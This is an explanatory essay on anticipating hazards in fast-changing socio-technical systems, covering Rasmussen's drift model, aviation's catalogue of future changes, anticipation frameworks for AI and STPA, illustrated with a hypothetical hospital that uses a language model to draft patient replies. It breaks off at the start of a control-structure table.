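# Anticipating hazards in fast-changing socio-technical systems and in the deployment of AI

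## Why does fast change defeat ordinary risk management?

In safety engineering, risk management means keeping a technology from injuring people, damaging property or doing other harm while it operates. The field developed around railways, ships, chemical plants, aircraft and nuclear reactors. A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as an injury or a breach of privacy. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. A ferry that sails with its bow doors open is in a hazardous state, and whether anyone drowns depends on its speed, its trim and the waves. A socio-technical system is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that design, run and govern it. The ferry's system includes the crew, the owner, the harbours and the maritime regulator as well as the hull.

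In most risk management, people identify hazards in one of two ways. Investigators study an accident and change the design or the rules to prevent a recurrence, or analysts examine a design once, before anyone uses it, for ways it could go wrong. Both methods take time, and the findings describe the system as it was when the work began. If the technology, its users and its rules change faster than that, the findings are out of date by the time they are ready. This is the argument for anticipatory hazard analysis, a systematic search for hazards that planned or expected changes could create, made before any accident reveals them.

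An imaginary hospital uses a language model, an AI system that produces text in response to text, to draft replies to patients' messages. Clinicians read the drafts and approve, correct or discard them. The supplier replaces the model with a newer one every six weeks. Losses would include a patient being harmed by following wrong advice, and a reply that gives one patient's details to another. One hazard is that a wrong draft reaches a clinician who has stopped reading drafts closely. The harm would depend on the mistake, since an error in a warfarin dose could be far more serious than one in parking directions.

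### Methods that need the design to hold still

Engineers have three classic methods for examining a design before it is used. In failure modes and effects analysis, an analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces how each failure would affect the whole system. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the drawing of a plant section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, pressure and temperature to identify possible deviations, such as "no flow". The team then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, an analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as an explosion, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

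All of this analysis assumes a parts list, a drawing or a known logic by which the parts combine, and its results hold only as long as the system matches that description. In the illustrative hospital, the language model changes every six weeks, and the ways it fails may change too, but the system diagram stays the same. If an analyst began an eight-week analysis on the day a model was installed, that model would have been replaced two weeks before the analysis was finished.

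Even an up-to-date parts list would not solve the problem, according to Leveson in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Failure modes analysis and fault trees both treat an accident as a chain of events, mostly component failures. This leaves no good place for managers' decisions, software errors, or the way people adapt their work over months and years. Leveson also wrote that early in the twentieth century a basic discovery took about 30 years to become a commercial product. By 2004 it took two or three, and the product might be obsolete in five. She compared the situation with high-pressure steam in the early nineteenth century, when boilers often exploded. The safety devices engineers added did not help, because nobody yet understood how pressure built up in a boiler or what corrosion did to it. Accident rates fell only well after the middle of the century. Engineers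 had time to learn the science because the basic technology stayed the same.

### Levels, time lags and feedback

The standard account of why organisations lose control of changing technology comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who worked on industrial risk. His paper *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes the control of a hazard as a stack of levels. Legislators at the top weigh safety against employment and trade. Regulators and industry associations turn laws into rules for particular kinds of workplace. A company turns the rules into policy, its managers turn policy into plans, and its staff act on the plans. The hazardous process is at the bottom, such as a reactor, a ship or, in the illustration, a queue of drafted medical advice.

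Decisions travel down this stack, and information has to travel up it as observations, logs, incident reports, safety reviews and finally public opinion. *Designing System Reforms*, which applies the framework to incident analysis, calls it "vertical integration" when both flows work, and warns that without it an organisation can lose control of the process. Rasmussen complained that each level had its own academic discipline, from law down to chemical engineering, so hardly anyone studied the interactions between levels.

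The levels also change at different speeds. Technology, at the bottom, changes fastest, management structures change more slowly, and legislation and regulation change slowest. Rasmussen, drawing on work by Baram, wrote that the American regulatory process typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate prescriptive rules. In that time, the hospital's supplier would replace the model between 52 and 87 times.

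Regulators had already found one way to avoid the delay. A "general duty clause" in American law requires employers to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and leaves them to work out how. People who know the context then make the detailed rules. Rasmussen approved, but he saw that local decision-makers must then know the hazards of their own process thoroughly, and that the regulator needs some evidence that they do, usually documents that the company has to disclose. Because the duty covers only recognised hazards, it also does little about the unrecognised ones that a new technology tends to bring.

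Control engineering distinguishes between open-loop and closed-loop control. In open-loop control, planners predict what will happen, write instructions and correct deviations from the plan. This works against disturbances that the planners foresaw. In closed-loop control, someone measures the actual state of the process, compares it with a target and acts on the difference, so they can respond even to unforeseen disturbances, provided these show up in the measurement. Rasmussen believed that safety in a changing society requires closed-loop control. For any hazard, an analyst should therefore identify everyone whose decisions affect it and check whether each of them has clear safety objectives, can see the present state of the process, is competent to act on what they see, and is committed to doing so.

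"No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," he wrote, and the hospital could easily measure the wrong thing. Its managers know how many messages clinicians answer in an hour, but they do not know how many approved replies contain an error unless someone checks a sample against the records. Delay also undermines control. If reports of harm take three months to reach the people who set the approval procedure, their corrections will apply to a model that the supplier has already replaced twice.

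Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) concluded in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* that where hazards and the sources of disturbance change frequently, responding to past accidents and incidents is no longer enough. An organisation needs an explicit safety target and a measurement of how safe it actually is. They also thought people were unusually good at this kind of adaptive control under the right conditions, and objected to treating them only as a source of error. But people's adaptability can also be dangerous, and Rasmussen's best-known contribution is a model of how.

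### Drift

*Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety* observes that most engineers think of the systems they build as static. Rasmussen thought of them as changing, and represented the state of an organisation's work as a point that wanders within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes broke. Beyond the second, the workload becomes more than staff can or will bear. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen.

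Managers push everyday practice away from economic failure by asking for more work at less cost. Staff push it away from overload by finding the way of doing a job that takes the least effort. Both pushes move practice toward the limit of safe operation, though neither group intends this. The way people work also varies, which Rasmussen compared to the Brownian movement of molecules in a gas, and through this variation people discover which shortcuts save effort. Drift is the gradual movement of everyday practice toward the limit of safe operation under pressure of cost and workload.

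Drift is hard to resist because some boundaries are harder to see than others. People readily notice an overspent budget or an exhausted nurse, but nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary lies. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that Rasmussen's diagram therefore has a second line for where people believe the boundary to be, and that line can move. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applied the model to patient safety. It found that when work strays past the accepted margin and no accident follows, the new position comes to look acceptable and the margin shifts outward to include it. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind* describes the same process in health care, where omitted safety procedures and thin staffing become normal if no patient visibly suffers.

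In the illustrative hospital, clinicians might begin by checking every draft against the patient's record. The drafts are nearly always good, the queue shrinks, and managers book more patients. After some months, the clinicians read only the first lines before pressing "approve", though nobody decided to abandon the check. Then the supplier installs a new model that makes fewer mistakes overall but makes them later in the text. The clinicians work as they did the week before, but the boundary of safe practice has moved. In a fast-changing system, existing practice can become unsafe in this way even if it doesn't drift.

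Designers of hazardous plants provide several independent layers of protection, a policy they call defence in depth. Rasmussen argues that when these defences overlap, breaching one has no visible effect because the others still hold. People therefore don't notice the breach, and under steady pressure on costs the defences tend to decay together. The shortcuts one person can safely take come to depend on those that others have taken in departments that person never visits. If the hospital's clinicians skim, an alert pharmacist may catch the wrong dose, and the clinicians will go on believing that skimming is safe, which is true only until the pharmacy adopts its own labour-saving software.

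Leveson explains the December 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in these terms. Before the leak, the company and its Indian subsidiary had shut off refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce in a series of separate cost-saving measures. A worker then left out a slip disk during pipe washing. Leveson argues that, given the state of the plant, some other mistake would have triggered the accident if this one had not. A similar leak had occurred the year before without the same consequences.

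Rasmussen's own example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 after leaving with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. His causal diagram goes back beyond the crew member's failure to close the doors to decisions in six areas: the design of the vessel, the design of the harbours, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. The ship was less stable because the shipyard had added equipment that increased its weight, truck companies routinely sent overweight loads, and passenger numbers exceeded the limit. Separately, managers transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais. The crew therefore had to change their docking procedure under time pressure, with standing orders and working patterns that encouraged unsafe shortcuts. Each decision saved money or time for the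 person who made it, but none of these people could see how the decisions would combine, as an analyst can with the whole diagram.

Rasmussen drew the diagram after the ship had capsized, which also limits the case as evidence. The other disasters he cites for migration toward accident (Bhopal, Flixborough, Chernobyl) come from accident reports too. Organisations that drifted for years without an accident, or that drifted and then corrected themselves, do not appear in such reports. The cases show that drift can precede a disaster, but not how often drift leads to one.

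In a 2021 paper, Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's diagram into a system dynamics model, a set of equations for quantities that feed back on one another, and used it to run simulations. They merged the economic and workload edges into one, so that the organisation's operating point moves up toward safety or down toward efficiency. Safety pressure pushes the point up when it nears the accepted margin, efficiency pressure pushes it down, and excursions disturb it. Two feedback loops are self-reinforcing. Each excursion past the margin that ends without an accident lowers the margin, which weakens the pressure for safety. The organisation's idea of acceptable efficiency also shifts, which strengthens the pressure to economise. Across a variety of scenarios, the simulated organisation crept toward the boundary and operated at high risk of catastrophic failure, as Rasmussen had predicted.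 The result shows that the pressures he named are enough to produce drift, even without a reckless manager or an incompetent worker, but it does not measure how fast any real company drifts.

*Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) extended the model to shipping companies, where managers ashore often do not hear about the shortcuts that overworked crews take. It gave workload its own edge again and compared a version in which managers knew only part of what crews did with one in which they knew all of it, running each 100 times. Over ten simulated years, the poorly informed company averaged 8.56 accidents and the well-informed one 4.99. The reduction stayed between 35 and 42 per cent for every period from one year to fifteen. The units are arbitrary and the inputs are assumptions, so the percentages are not a forecast for any fleet,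 but the direction of the result supports Rasmussen's emphasis on the upward flow of information.

Rasmussen doubted that a wider safety margin would last, since people tend to use it up, and he cited radar on ships and anti-lock brakes on cars as examples. Safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He put more hope in identifying the boundaries of safe operation explicitly, making them visible to the people at work, and letting those people practise near them. This requires knowing where the boundaries are, and industries have tried to find them in very different ways.

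### Three strategies and the gap between them

Rasmussen sorted hazards by how often accidents happen and how much harm each one does. He observed that a mature society accepts accidents roughly in inverse proportion to their harm, so it tolerates an accident ten times as harmful about a tenth as often. Three strategies for managing risk have developed, each suited to a different part of the range from frequent, minor accidents to rare, severe ones.

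Safety managers manage frequent, small accidents, such as injuries at work, empirically, by counting injuries, looking for patterns and adjusting. Protection against occasional, medium-sized accidents, such as hotel fires, train collisions and aircraft crashes, evolves as investigators study the latest accident and designers add a defence against that kind. When a single accident would be intolerable, as in nuclear power, engineers cannot wait to learn from experience, so they use an analytical strategy. They predict how an accident would unfold, install several independent defences and use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how likely all of them are to fail at once.

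A system that changes quickly and can produce rare, large accidents fits none of these well. Counting requires many events from the same system. Suppose the illustrative hospital sends 10,000 drafted replies during the six-week life of one model, and none does serious harm. If *n* independent trials produce no harm, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 3 in 10,000. To show this way that the rate is below one in a million, the hospital would need three million harmless replies. At its volume, that would take about 35 years and 300 models, and the result would be an average over all 300, of which 299 would no longer be in use.

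The evolutionary strategy works only if the next system resembles the one that failed. An airline can fit a new warning device to aircraft of the same type as the one that crashed. A hospital that learns in March what went wrong with the model it used in January, and has since replaced, may find that the new model doesn't make that mistake, or makes a subtler version that the new safeguard misses. The strategy also requires an accident to happen first, which is a more basic objection to relying on it for rare and very large accidents.

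That leaves analysis, which in principle needs no accident history. But Rasmussen reserved it for well-defined hazards in tightly coupled systems whose structure determines how an accident will run, such as a reactor with known barriers. If three independent defences each fail once in a hundred demands, all three will fail together once in a million. If two of them have stopped working unnoticed, the figure is once in a hundred. Engineers guard against this by checking each defence separately during operation, which they can do even though nobody can observe the joint failure. The assumptions of the original analysis then become the standard that staff must keep to. In the hospital, a measured failure rate for the clinicians' check applies to one model's mistakes and the clinicians' habits at the time. The defences also may not be independent, because a fluent and plausible error may get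 past both an automatic filter and a tired reader.

Rasmussen wrote that his classification of hazards needed reconsidering given the pace of change, and that more research was needed on how to make the boundaries of safe operation explicit in loosely structured work. He suggested a "live" risk analysis that would draw on data about operation, maintenance and management as they came in. The proposal assumes that the data stay accurate long enough to be useful.

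### The present pace

Rasmussen was writing about tankers and process plants, where a design might last decades. In AI, the hospital example's supplier, with its six-week cycle, is fairly realistic. When Google DeepMind released its Gemini 4 Neon model on 18 November 2026, it was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). In September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) had reported a rate about half as fast. According to Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026), Neon also replaced an earlier model, Argon, in the Gemini app, so people who opened the same app got a different model.

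Published scores are a poor guide to how replacing one model with another will affect a particular use. Neon scored one point higher on Artificial Analysis's general index than Gemini 4 Carbon, which was released three weeks earlier. It also produced text nearly twice as fast and used about 15 per cent more text per task. A hospital that uses a model to draft letters to patients would want to know whether the new model makes the same kinds of mistakes as the old one, and in the same places, but it can't learn this from a one-point gain on a general index.

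Models' abilities are changing along with the products. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months and had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. That rate is a tenfold increase in a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024, by the estimate in *METR time horizons now 10x year*. Because the tasks are mainly programming, they do not measure how well a model answers a worried patient, but the abilities they measure do affect what people will ask models to do. At this rate, the horizon would double more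 than three times between a hospital's yearly reviews of its procedures, and staff who began by having a model draft replies may by the next review be having it order tests.

Measurement has also had trouble keeping up with AI models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind its original estimate mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as models improved.

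## How can hazards be found in changes that have not happened yet?

In 1999 a group of aviation specialists set out to find hazards in future changes. The group, which became known as the Future Aviation Safety Team, worked for JSSI, a safety programme that Europe's aviation regulators had started in 1998. By contrast, accident investigators have to wait for an accident, and evaluators such as METR can measure a model only once it exists.

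### Autopsy, stethoscope, prognosis

*Aviation Safety Concerns for the Future* (Smith, Roelen and den Hertog, 2016) divides the ways of finding hazards into historic, diagnostic and prognostic approaches. In the historic approach, analysts learn from past accidents. In the diagnostic approach, they search reports from everyday operation for the precursors of accidents. Both approaches need events to study. In the prognostic approach, analysts start from a coming change and ask what hazards it might create, so that somebody can remove them before they appear. The paper compares the three approaches, in order, to an autopsy, a stethoscope on a living patient's chest, and advice about changing one's habits to live longer.

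The group's founding report, JSSI (2000), argues for adding the third approach because nobody has data about a change's effects at the moment it happens. Where nothing has changed, people have probably already collected and examined the data. The group therefore adopted the main principle that future hazards are undesirable consequences of changes. It used "future hazard" to mean a hazard that nobody has identified yet, though it may already exist. Boeing's representative in the group estimated that about 70 per cent of design-related accidents followed from a change in the assumptions on which engineers had based the design.

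### A catalogue of changes

An area of change is a trend or planned change that could affect safety, recorded before anyone says which hazards it brings. The group was strict about listing changes rather than hazards. When a panel of engine specialists commented on the draft list and raised the problem of large flocking birds, the group replied that birds were more a hazard than a change. It noted them beside an existing entry, the trend toward building runways next to water. That trend could also bring flooding or make a rescue harder, which an entry headed "birds" would have left out.

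The first list had 145 areas of change in 11 categories. The largest category, with 31 entries, was the environment, which covered the political, economic and social setting of aviation as well as the climate. Aircraft had 27 entries, air navigation 23 and crew 18. The list included both planned changes, such as a new air traffic system, and unintended ones. For each entry, the group estimated when the change would begin and looked for an indicator that analysts could use to check whether it was happening. The team later described its horizon as five to twenty years.

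Listing the changes is the first of eight steps. A panel then ranks the areas and selects some for study. Specialists choose a suitable method for each area and use it to find hazards. The group next combines the hazards from different areas, checks and ranks them, develops measures against the most important, and proposes these to the regulators. Finally, it monitors the effects and starts again. Areas and hazards that are not selected go on a watch list. In 2000 the group had not yet decided how often to repeat the cycle.

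Nobody can study 145 areas closely, and the group worried that an unranked list would lead to costly and unfounded decisions. It chose the analytic hierarchy process, which breaks one large judgement into many small ones. Participants compare two items at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. The method then calculates the weights that best fit all these ratios, using the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons. A "consistency ratio" measures how far the answers contradict one another. For example, someone who rates A three times as important as B, and B twice as important as C, should rate A six times as important as C.

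Comparing *n* items in this way takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgements, which is 55 for the 11 categories and 10,440 for the 145 areas. Thirteen people tried the technique on the categories alone and found that even this took a lot of thought. They recommended splitting any larger set into groups of seven or fewer. JSSI also warned that panels tend to favour whatever they discussed first or heard last, and that one persuasive member can sway the rest.

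About 90 aviation professionals ranked the areas in a series of workshops and put "reliance on automation supporting a complex air transportation system" first. The team then studied automation on the flight deck, found 286 hazards and reduced them to 21 priorities. It also surveyed more than 190 pilots, who had flown 10,000 hours on average. By 2004 it was warning that pilots would have trouble keeping up their manual skills, and that stress would rise quickly in a crew that did not understand what the automation was commanding the aircraft to do.

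### When two changes meet

The team expected many of the least obvious hazards to come from combinations of changes. To look for these, the working group drew a grid of over 1,200 cells, with about 115 areas of change down the side and the 11 categories across the top. Members put a cross wherever a change might affect a category, even if only one person saw the connection. The grid can record that a new kind of aircraft will affect maintenance, but not how. A catalogue of 120 areas contains 7,140 pairs, too many to discuss one by one, and the grid helps a team decide where to look.

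Masson and Morier (2012), in *Methodology to Assess Future Risks*, developed this part of the method with the team for the European Aviation Safety Agency. They point out that safety measures can also interact. Engineers have added one cockpit warning after another, each to alert the crew to some undesired condition. In several accidents, the combined warnings contributed to crews losing track of the aircraft's energy (its speed and height). Masson and Morier therefore advise analysts to search for hazards again after choosing safety measures, and to check whether coming changes will weaken any of those measures.

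The analysts also list watch items, which are observable signs that a particular future is arriving and that its hazards may come with it. Watch items can be non-technical and can come from outside aviation. For example, Smith and colleagues suggested following how insurers and carmakers settle liability for self-driving cars, because the aerospace industry might adopt the same approach.

### Hazards that no failure produces

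An analyst who starts from a list of changes still has to think of the hazards. The usual method is to go through a system's functions and ask how each could fail. In air traffic control, for instance, the analyst asks what happens if information is missing or misleading, and whether anybody would notice. This method overlooks hazards that arise while everything works. Safety researchers call these hazards "functionally unimaginable". For example, a controller may come to depend too much on an alarm because it is so reliable. Similarly, an analysis of the procedure for crossing a runway would probably leave out a lost pilot who taxis onto the runway without meaning to cross it.

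Researchers at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) designed a form of brainstorming to find hazards in planned operations. The group has at most six people, and most of the ideas come from a working controller and a working pilot, neither of whom can have helped design the operation. After a short briefing, the group names anything that might make the operation less safe, however unlikely or trivial it seems. Nobody may criticise a suggestion, estimate its risk or propose a solution, since analysing a single hazard could use up the whole session. Masson and Morier give the same rules and add frequent coffee breaks and a bottle of wine as a prize for the most creative hazard.

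The moderator privately lists hazards beforehand and uses the list to steer the group toward neglected topics without naming the hazards themselves. Afterwards the moderator compares this list with the experts' list. If all the experts' hazards fall within the prepared categories, the moderator probably steered too hard. The functional analysis comes second so that it doesn't narrow the experts' thinking. The team then goes through the areas of change, asking whether each one makes a known hazard more likely, creates a new hazard in combination with another change, breaks a design assumption, or leaves operators less skilled. The case for combining the three techniques is reasonable, but the method's developers illustrated the gain with overlapping ovals and did not count the extra hazards in a trial.

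### A list for the hospital

The illustrative hospital could draw up a short catalogue of its own:

- The supplier replaces the model every six weeks.
- The supplier lets the model read more of each patient's file, including old messages.
- More patients use a chatbot to write their messages to the hospital.
- Insurers begin to pay for each message answered.
- Managers give each clinician more patients, because drafting saves time.
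- New clinicians arrive who have never answered messages without a draft.

The first four changes come from outside the hospital and the last two from inside. Six areas make 15 pairs, few enough to discuss in an afternoon. The second and third changes, for example, could create a hazard together. A patient describes chest pain to a chatbot, which writes a fluent message that mentions "my angina", though no clinician has diagnosed angina. If the hospital's model reads only the latest message, a clinician may notice the word, ask about it and move on. If the model also reads old messages but patients write in their own words, those messages do little harm because they are obviously the patient's. With both changes, the message enters the file in March, and in May the model reads "angina" as part of the patient's history and drafts advice accordingly.

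The hazard is that patients' files contain diagnoses nobody made, and the model bases its drafts on them. The hospital's main safety measure is to have a clinician check the draft against the file, but even a careful clinician would miss the error because the two agree. The hospital could track how many messages name a diagnosis missing from the clinical notes, and watch for any announcement by the supplier that the model can read longer files. It could also store patients' messages separately and label them before either change has gone far.

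The aviation group took about ten months to produce its first list, and the hospital would go through seven models in that time. But none of the six entries describes a particular version of the model, so a list like this can stay useful through several replacements. An analysis of one model's failures would be out of date by then.

### The list against 247 accidents

Smith, den Hertog and Roelen (2016), in *Transformational Phenomena as Predictors of Aircraft Accidents*, checked the team's catalogue against what had happened since. They took the fatal accidents worldwide from 2004 to 2014 that involved commercial flights by fixed-wing aircraft of more than 5,700 kilograms, leaving out military, ferry, air ambulance and agricultural flights. That gave 247 accidents. For each one, the team consulted an accident database, investigation reports and trade magazines, and chose up to three areas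 of change that seemed relevant. It found at least one for 178 accidents, or 72 per cent. For the other 69, no area fitted or the team knew too little about the accident. Of the 120 areas then in the catalogue, 43 matched at least one accident. The nine commonest were these:

| Area of change | Catalogue number | Accidents matched |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and political crises | 265 | 48 |
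| Low-cost airlines | 125 | 44 |
| Small operators flying ageing aircraft | 252 | 42 |
| Reliance on automation | 13 | 40 |
| More cargo flights | 114 | 39 |
| Reliance on procedures for safety | 282 | 19 |
| Work pace and costs affecting crew alertness | 205 | 16 |
| Pilots moving quickly from simple to complex aircraft | 122 | 10 |
| Too few qualified mechanics away from home base | 256 | 8 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that changes catalogued years earlier were "directly implicated" in most of the fatal accidents. Their method does not support so strong a claim, because they define a match as a change that was relevant to the sequence of events, whether or not it caused or contributed to the accident. The people who judged relevance also belonged to the team that kept the list.

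The figure of 72 per cent means little without another list to compare it with, because a long list will match many accidents by chance. Suppose that each of 120 entries had a 1 in 100 chance of fitting any given accident, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would fit is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 per cent. A very short list might also have done well. Most of the 48 accidents in the top row involved African operators, and passengers died on airlines from the world's 30 poorest jurisdictions at 57 times the rate on airlines from the 30 richest. A list written in 2004 with the single entry "airlines in very poor countries" would have matched many of the same crashes.

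The catalogue also changed while the accidents were happening. It had nearly 150 entries at the start, about 220 by 2008 and 120 when the team made its comparison. Five of the nine areas in the table, which account for 133 of its 266 matches, have catalogue numbers above 200. If the team numbered entries in the order it added them, these five came after the original list. The team may have added some of them because of accidents that the test then counted as matches.

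The result for automation is better evidence. Ninety professionals had ranked it first before the period began, and it came fourth of 120, with 40 accidents. Some of these accidents fit the team's specific warning about crews who do not understand their automation. In February 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 caused the automatic throttle to reduce thrust near Amsterdam, and the crew didn't realise why. In July 2013, the crew of an Asiana Boeing 777 selected an autopilot mode without realising that this cancelled automatic speed protection. Comparing the whole ranking with the later matches would have been a stronger test, but Smith and colleagues give only this one result.

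The warning did not prevent those crashes, but some of the team's ideas spread. The Future Aviation Safety Team says that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, has adopted the team's division into historic, diagnostic and prognostic approaches. European rules require aviation companies to manage the safety risks of a change, and Masson and Morier offer their method as a way to do so. The team no longer has a formal remit, though former members continue the work with support from NASA and NLR. When a committee of the US National Academies began to study new hazards for Congress and the Federal Aviation Administration, it knew of no significant efforts to look beyond hazards already identified. Its first report, *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation*, concentrates on changes that strain existing safety measures or undermine the assumptions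 behind them. For example, airlines adopted lithium-ion batteries before anyone fully understood how differently they fail from older types. Finance specialists may also replace engineers at the top of aviation companies, a less visible change that the committee regards as a form of drift.

The committee planned to use horizon scanning, in which people from different fields look for small, local developments that might grow. It cites a scan of "insider threats" to the American defence workforce, meaning harm done by the workforce's own members. The organisers were already examining cybersecurity. Participants added climate change, reasoning that disruption and displacement can damage mental health. They could not say how strong the effect would be, but thought it deserved some monitoring.

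### Forecasts that fail

People who predict the social effects of technology have a poor record. Writers warned in the 2000s and 2010s that personalised news would shut readers into "filter bubbles", but later research found that the effects were much more complicated. After capable language models appeared, some scholars expected synthetic text to wreck democratic elections, but this did not happen in the elections of 2024. Such forecasts go wrong because people find unexpected uses for a technology, and because laws, companies and habits also change. Critics conclude that anticipation is mostly guesswork and distracts from the harm technologies are doing now.

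The usual reply is that a list of changes to watch doesn't commit anyone to one future. The hospital's entry about patients and chatbots is conditional: if the trend continues, certain hazards become possible, and certain signs will appear first. The method can also handle changing institutions, since the catalogue includes them. Masson and Morier make the same idea more formal. Their analysts write several scenarios and add a category for futures they have not thought of. They then assess each scenario as though it were certain and weight the results by how likely it is. Because uncertainty shrinks as time passes, they repeat the exercise periodically.

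I think this reply works, but a list that doesn't predict a particular future is very hard to prove wrong, and every added entry raises the chance of a match later. The team has to rank the areas or name a watch item before it makes a claim that events could refute. The reply is also most convincing for modest extensions of existing systems and institutions. For example, a hospital can say something useful about a model that reads longer files, but much less about one that runs the hospital.

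### Acting on what one foresees

Accuracy may be the wrong standard. Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, observe that if developers foresee a harm and prevent it, their forecast turns out to be false even though they succeeded. Some of the 77 areas of change that matched no accident could be such successes. Others could be false alarms or changes that have yet to take effect, and counting accidents doesn't show which are which.

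Katzman and colleagues, writing for people who build AI systems, argue that computer scientists tend to treat anticipation as prediction and then dismiss it as impossible. They argue that those who do attempt it often list harms without acting on them, and look mainly at technical errors. Katzman and colleagues propose a process called P-FAGE (planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation), which draws on future studies, safety engineering and research on the governance of new technologies.

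Planning comes first because it limits which hazards a team can later find. The team decides who takes part, where the system's boundaries lie, which outcomes to look for, which foresight methods to use and how it will respond to what it finds. In one imagined case, the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers a chatbot to veterans waiting for a mental health appointment. If the team draws the boundary around the app, it will look for bad answers. If it includes the counselling service, it may foresee that veterans will come to depend on the app and stop seeing counsellors, or that officials will cite heavy use of the app as a reason to cut in-person appointments.

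Foresight can combine user workshops with red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. In the action stage, the developers reduce the risks they have found, involve others where a risk is beyond their control, and consider abandoning the system if too much risk remains. They also prepare for harms they have missed. For the chatbot, this includes deciding before launch whether it should alert the police when a veteran seems to be in danger, or use a form of support that veterans have chosen. Evaluation then covers how the team searched for hazards, what it recorded, and whether it acted on what it learned.

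Katzman and colleagues want regulators to use the same questions after an AI system has done harm. Developers are supposed to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" harms under several policies that don't define the term. Under the proposal, a regulator would examine the developer's process and hold the company liable if it skipped a stage or did one badly. Katzman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out the standards for such a judgement, and that some companies would treat the process as paperwork. Even so, a developer that published a list of possible harms and did nothing about them would clearly fail.

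## How can a system be analysed before it is finished, or while it is being altered?

An analyst looking for hazards can start from a map of the system instead of a catalogue of changes. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, the map shows who or what controls each part of the system. Engineers can draw it while the design is still rough and update it as the design changes. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based the method on her account of why accidents happen.

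### Safety as a control problem

The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, had engines to slow its descent and software to shut them off when sensors on its legs signalled touchdown. The sensors normally also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software's written requirements did not mention this. Although the legs, sensors, engines and software all worked as specified, the software registered the false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

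Leveson calls this a system accident, a term she takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Such an accident arises from how components interact, even if none of them has failed. Leveson argues in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) that system accidents matter more now because engineers have become better at preventing component failures. Some standard protections against failure, such as duplicating a part, may even make system accidents more likely.

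Leveson's alternative is a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A safe system has to satisfy certain constraints. Aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, for instance, and air traffic control exists partly to enforce this. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint. A broken part is one possible reason, so the model still covers the accidents that older methods explain. Leveson counts training, insurance and law as controls, along with valves and software.

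The idea of stacked levels of control comes from Rasmussen, but Leveson thinks he and Svedung kept too much of the older approach. Their diagrams still show a chain of events at each level, and their method concentrates on protecting people after a hazard has arisen. This focus suits a chemical plant, which operators can shut down. Leveson keeps Rasmussen's account of drift, but she wants designers to remove or control the hazard in the basic design.

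Every controller, human or automatic, acts on a model of what it controls, which Leveson calls its process model. This model covers the present state of the process, the desired state, and the ways the process can change state (Fleming and Leveson, 2015, *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*). In software it may be just a few variables, and in the lander one of these had the wrong value.

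A process model can also become false because somebody changes something elsewhere. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for analysts, describe a day when rental cars halted Washington State's car ferries. A rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry. When the boats docked, the rental cars would not start, and the ferries had to wait for tow trucks. The device had worked as intended, but the ferry operator's assumption that passengers could drive their cars off had been correct only until the rental company installed it.

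### STPA, step by step

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first asks the people with a stake in the system which losses they want to prevent. The analyst then lists the hazards, describing each as a state of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten. They warn against naming a component in a hazard, because this narrows the search too early. They also warn against using the word "unsafe", because the hazard should define what unsafe means.

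The illustrative hospital might begin with these:

- Loss 1: a patient dies or suffers an injury.
- Loss 2: somebody sees private medical information that they have no right to see.
- Hazard 1: a patient receives advice that is wrong for their condition. This can lead to loss 1.
- Hazard 2: a patient receives a message containing another patient's details. This can lead to loss 2.

The list of hazards does not include a clinician who has stopped reading drafts closely, because in STPA inattention is a possible cause of hazard 1, and analysts look for causes later. If the analyst listed "inattentive clinician" at this stage, the team might overlook the other ways wrong advice can reach a patient.

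The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system, such as "patients must receive only advice that fits their condition". The analyst also writes constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if wrong advice goes out, the hospital must find out and reach the patient before the advice does harm.

**The control structure.** The analyst then draws the system as a set of control loops. Commands run downward, and feedback runs upward. The hospital's loops would look like this:

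| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
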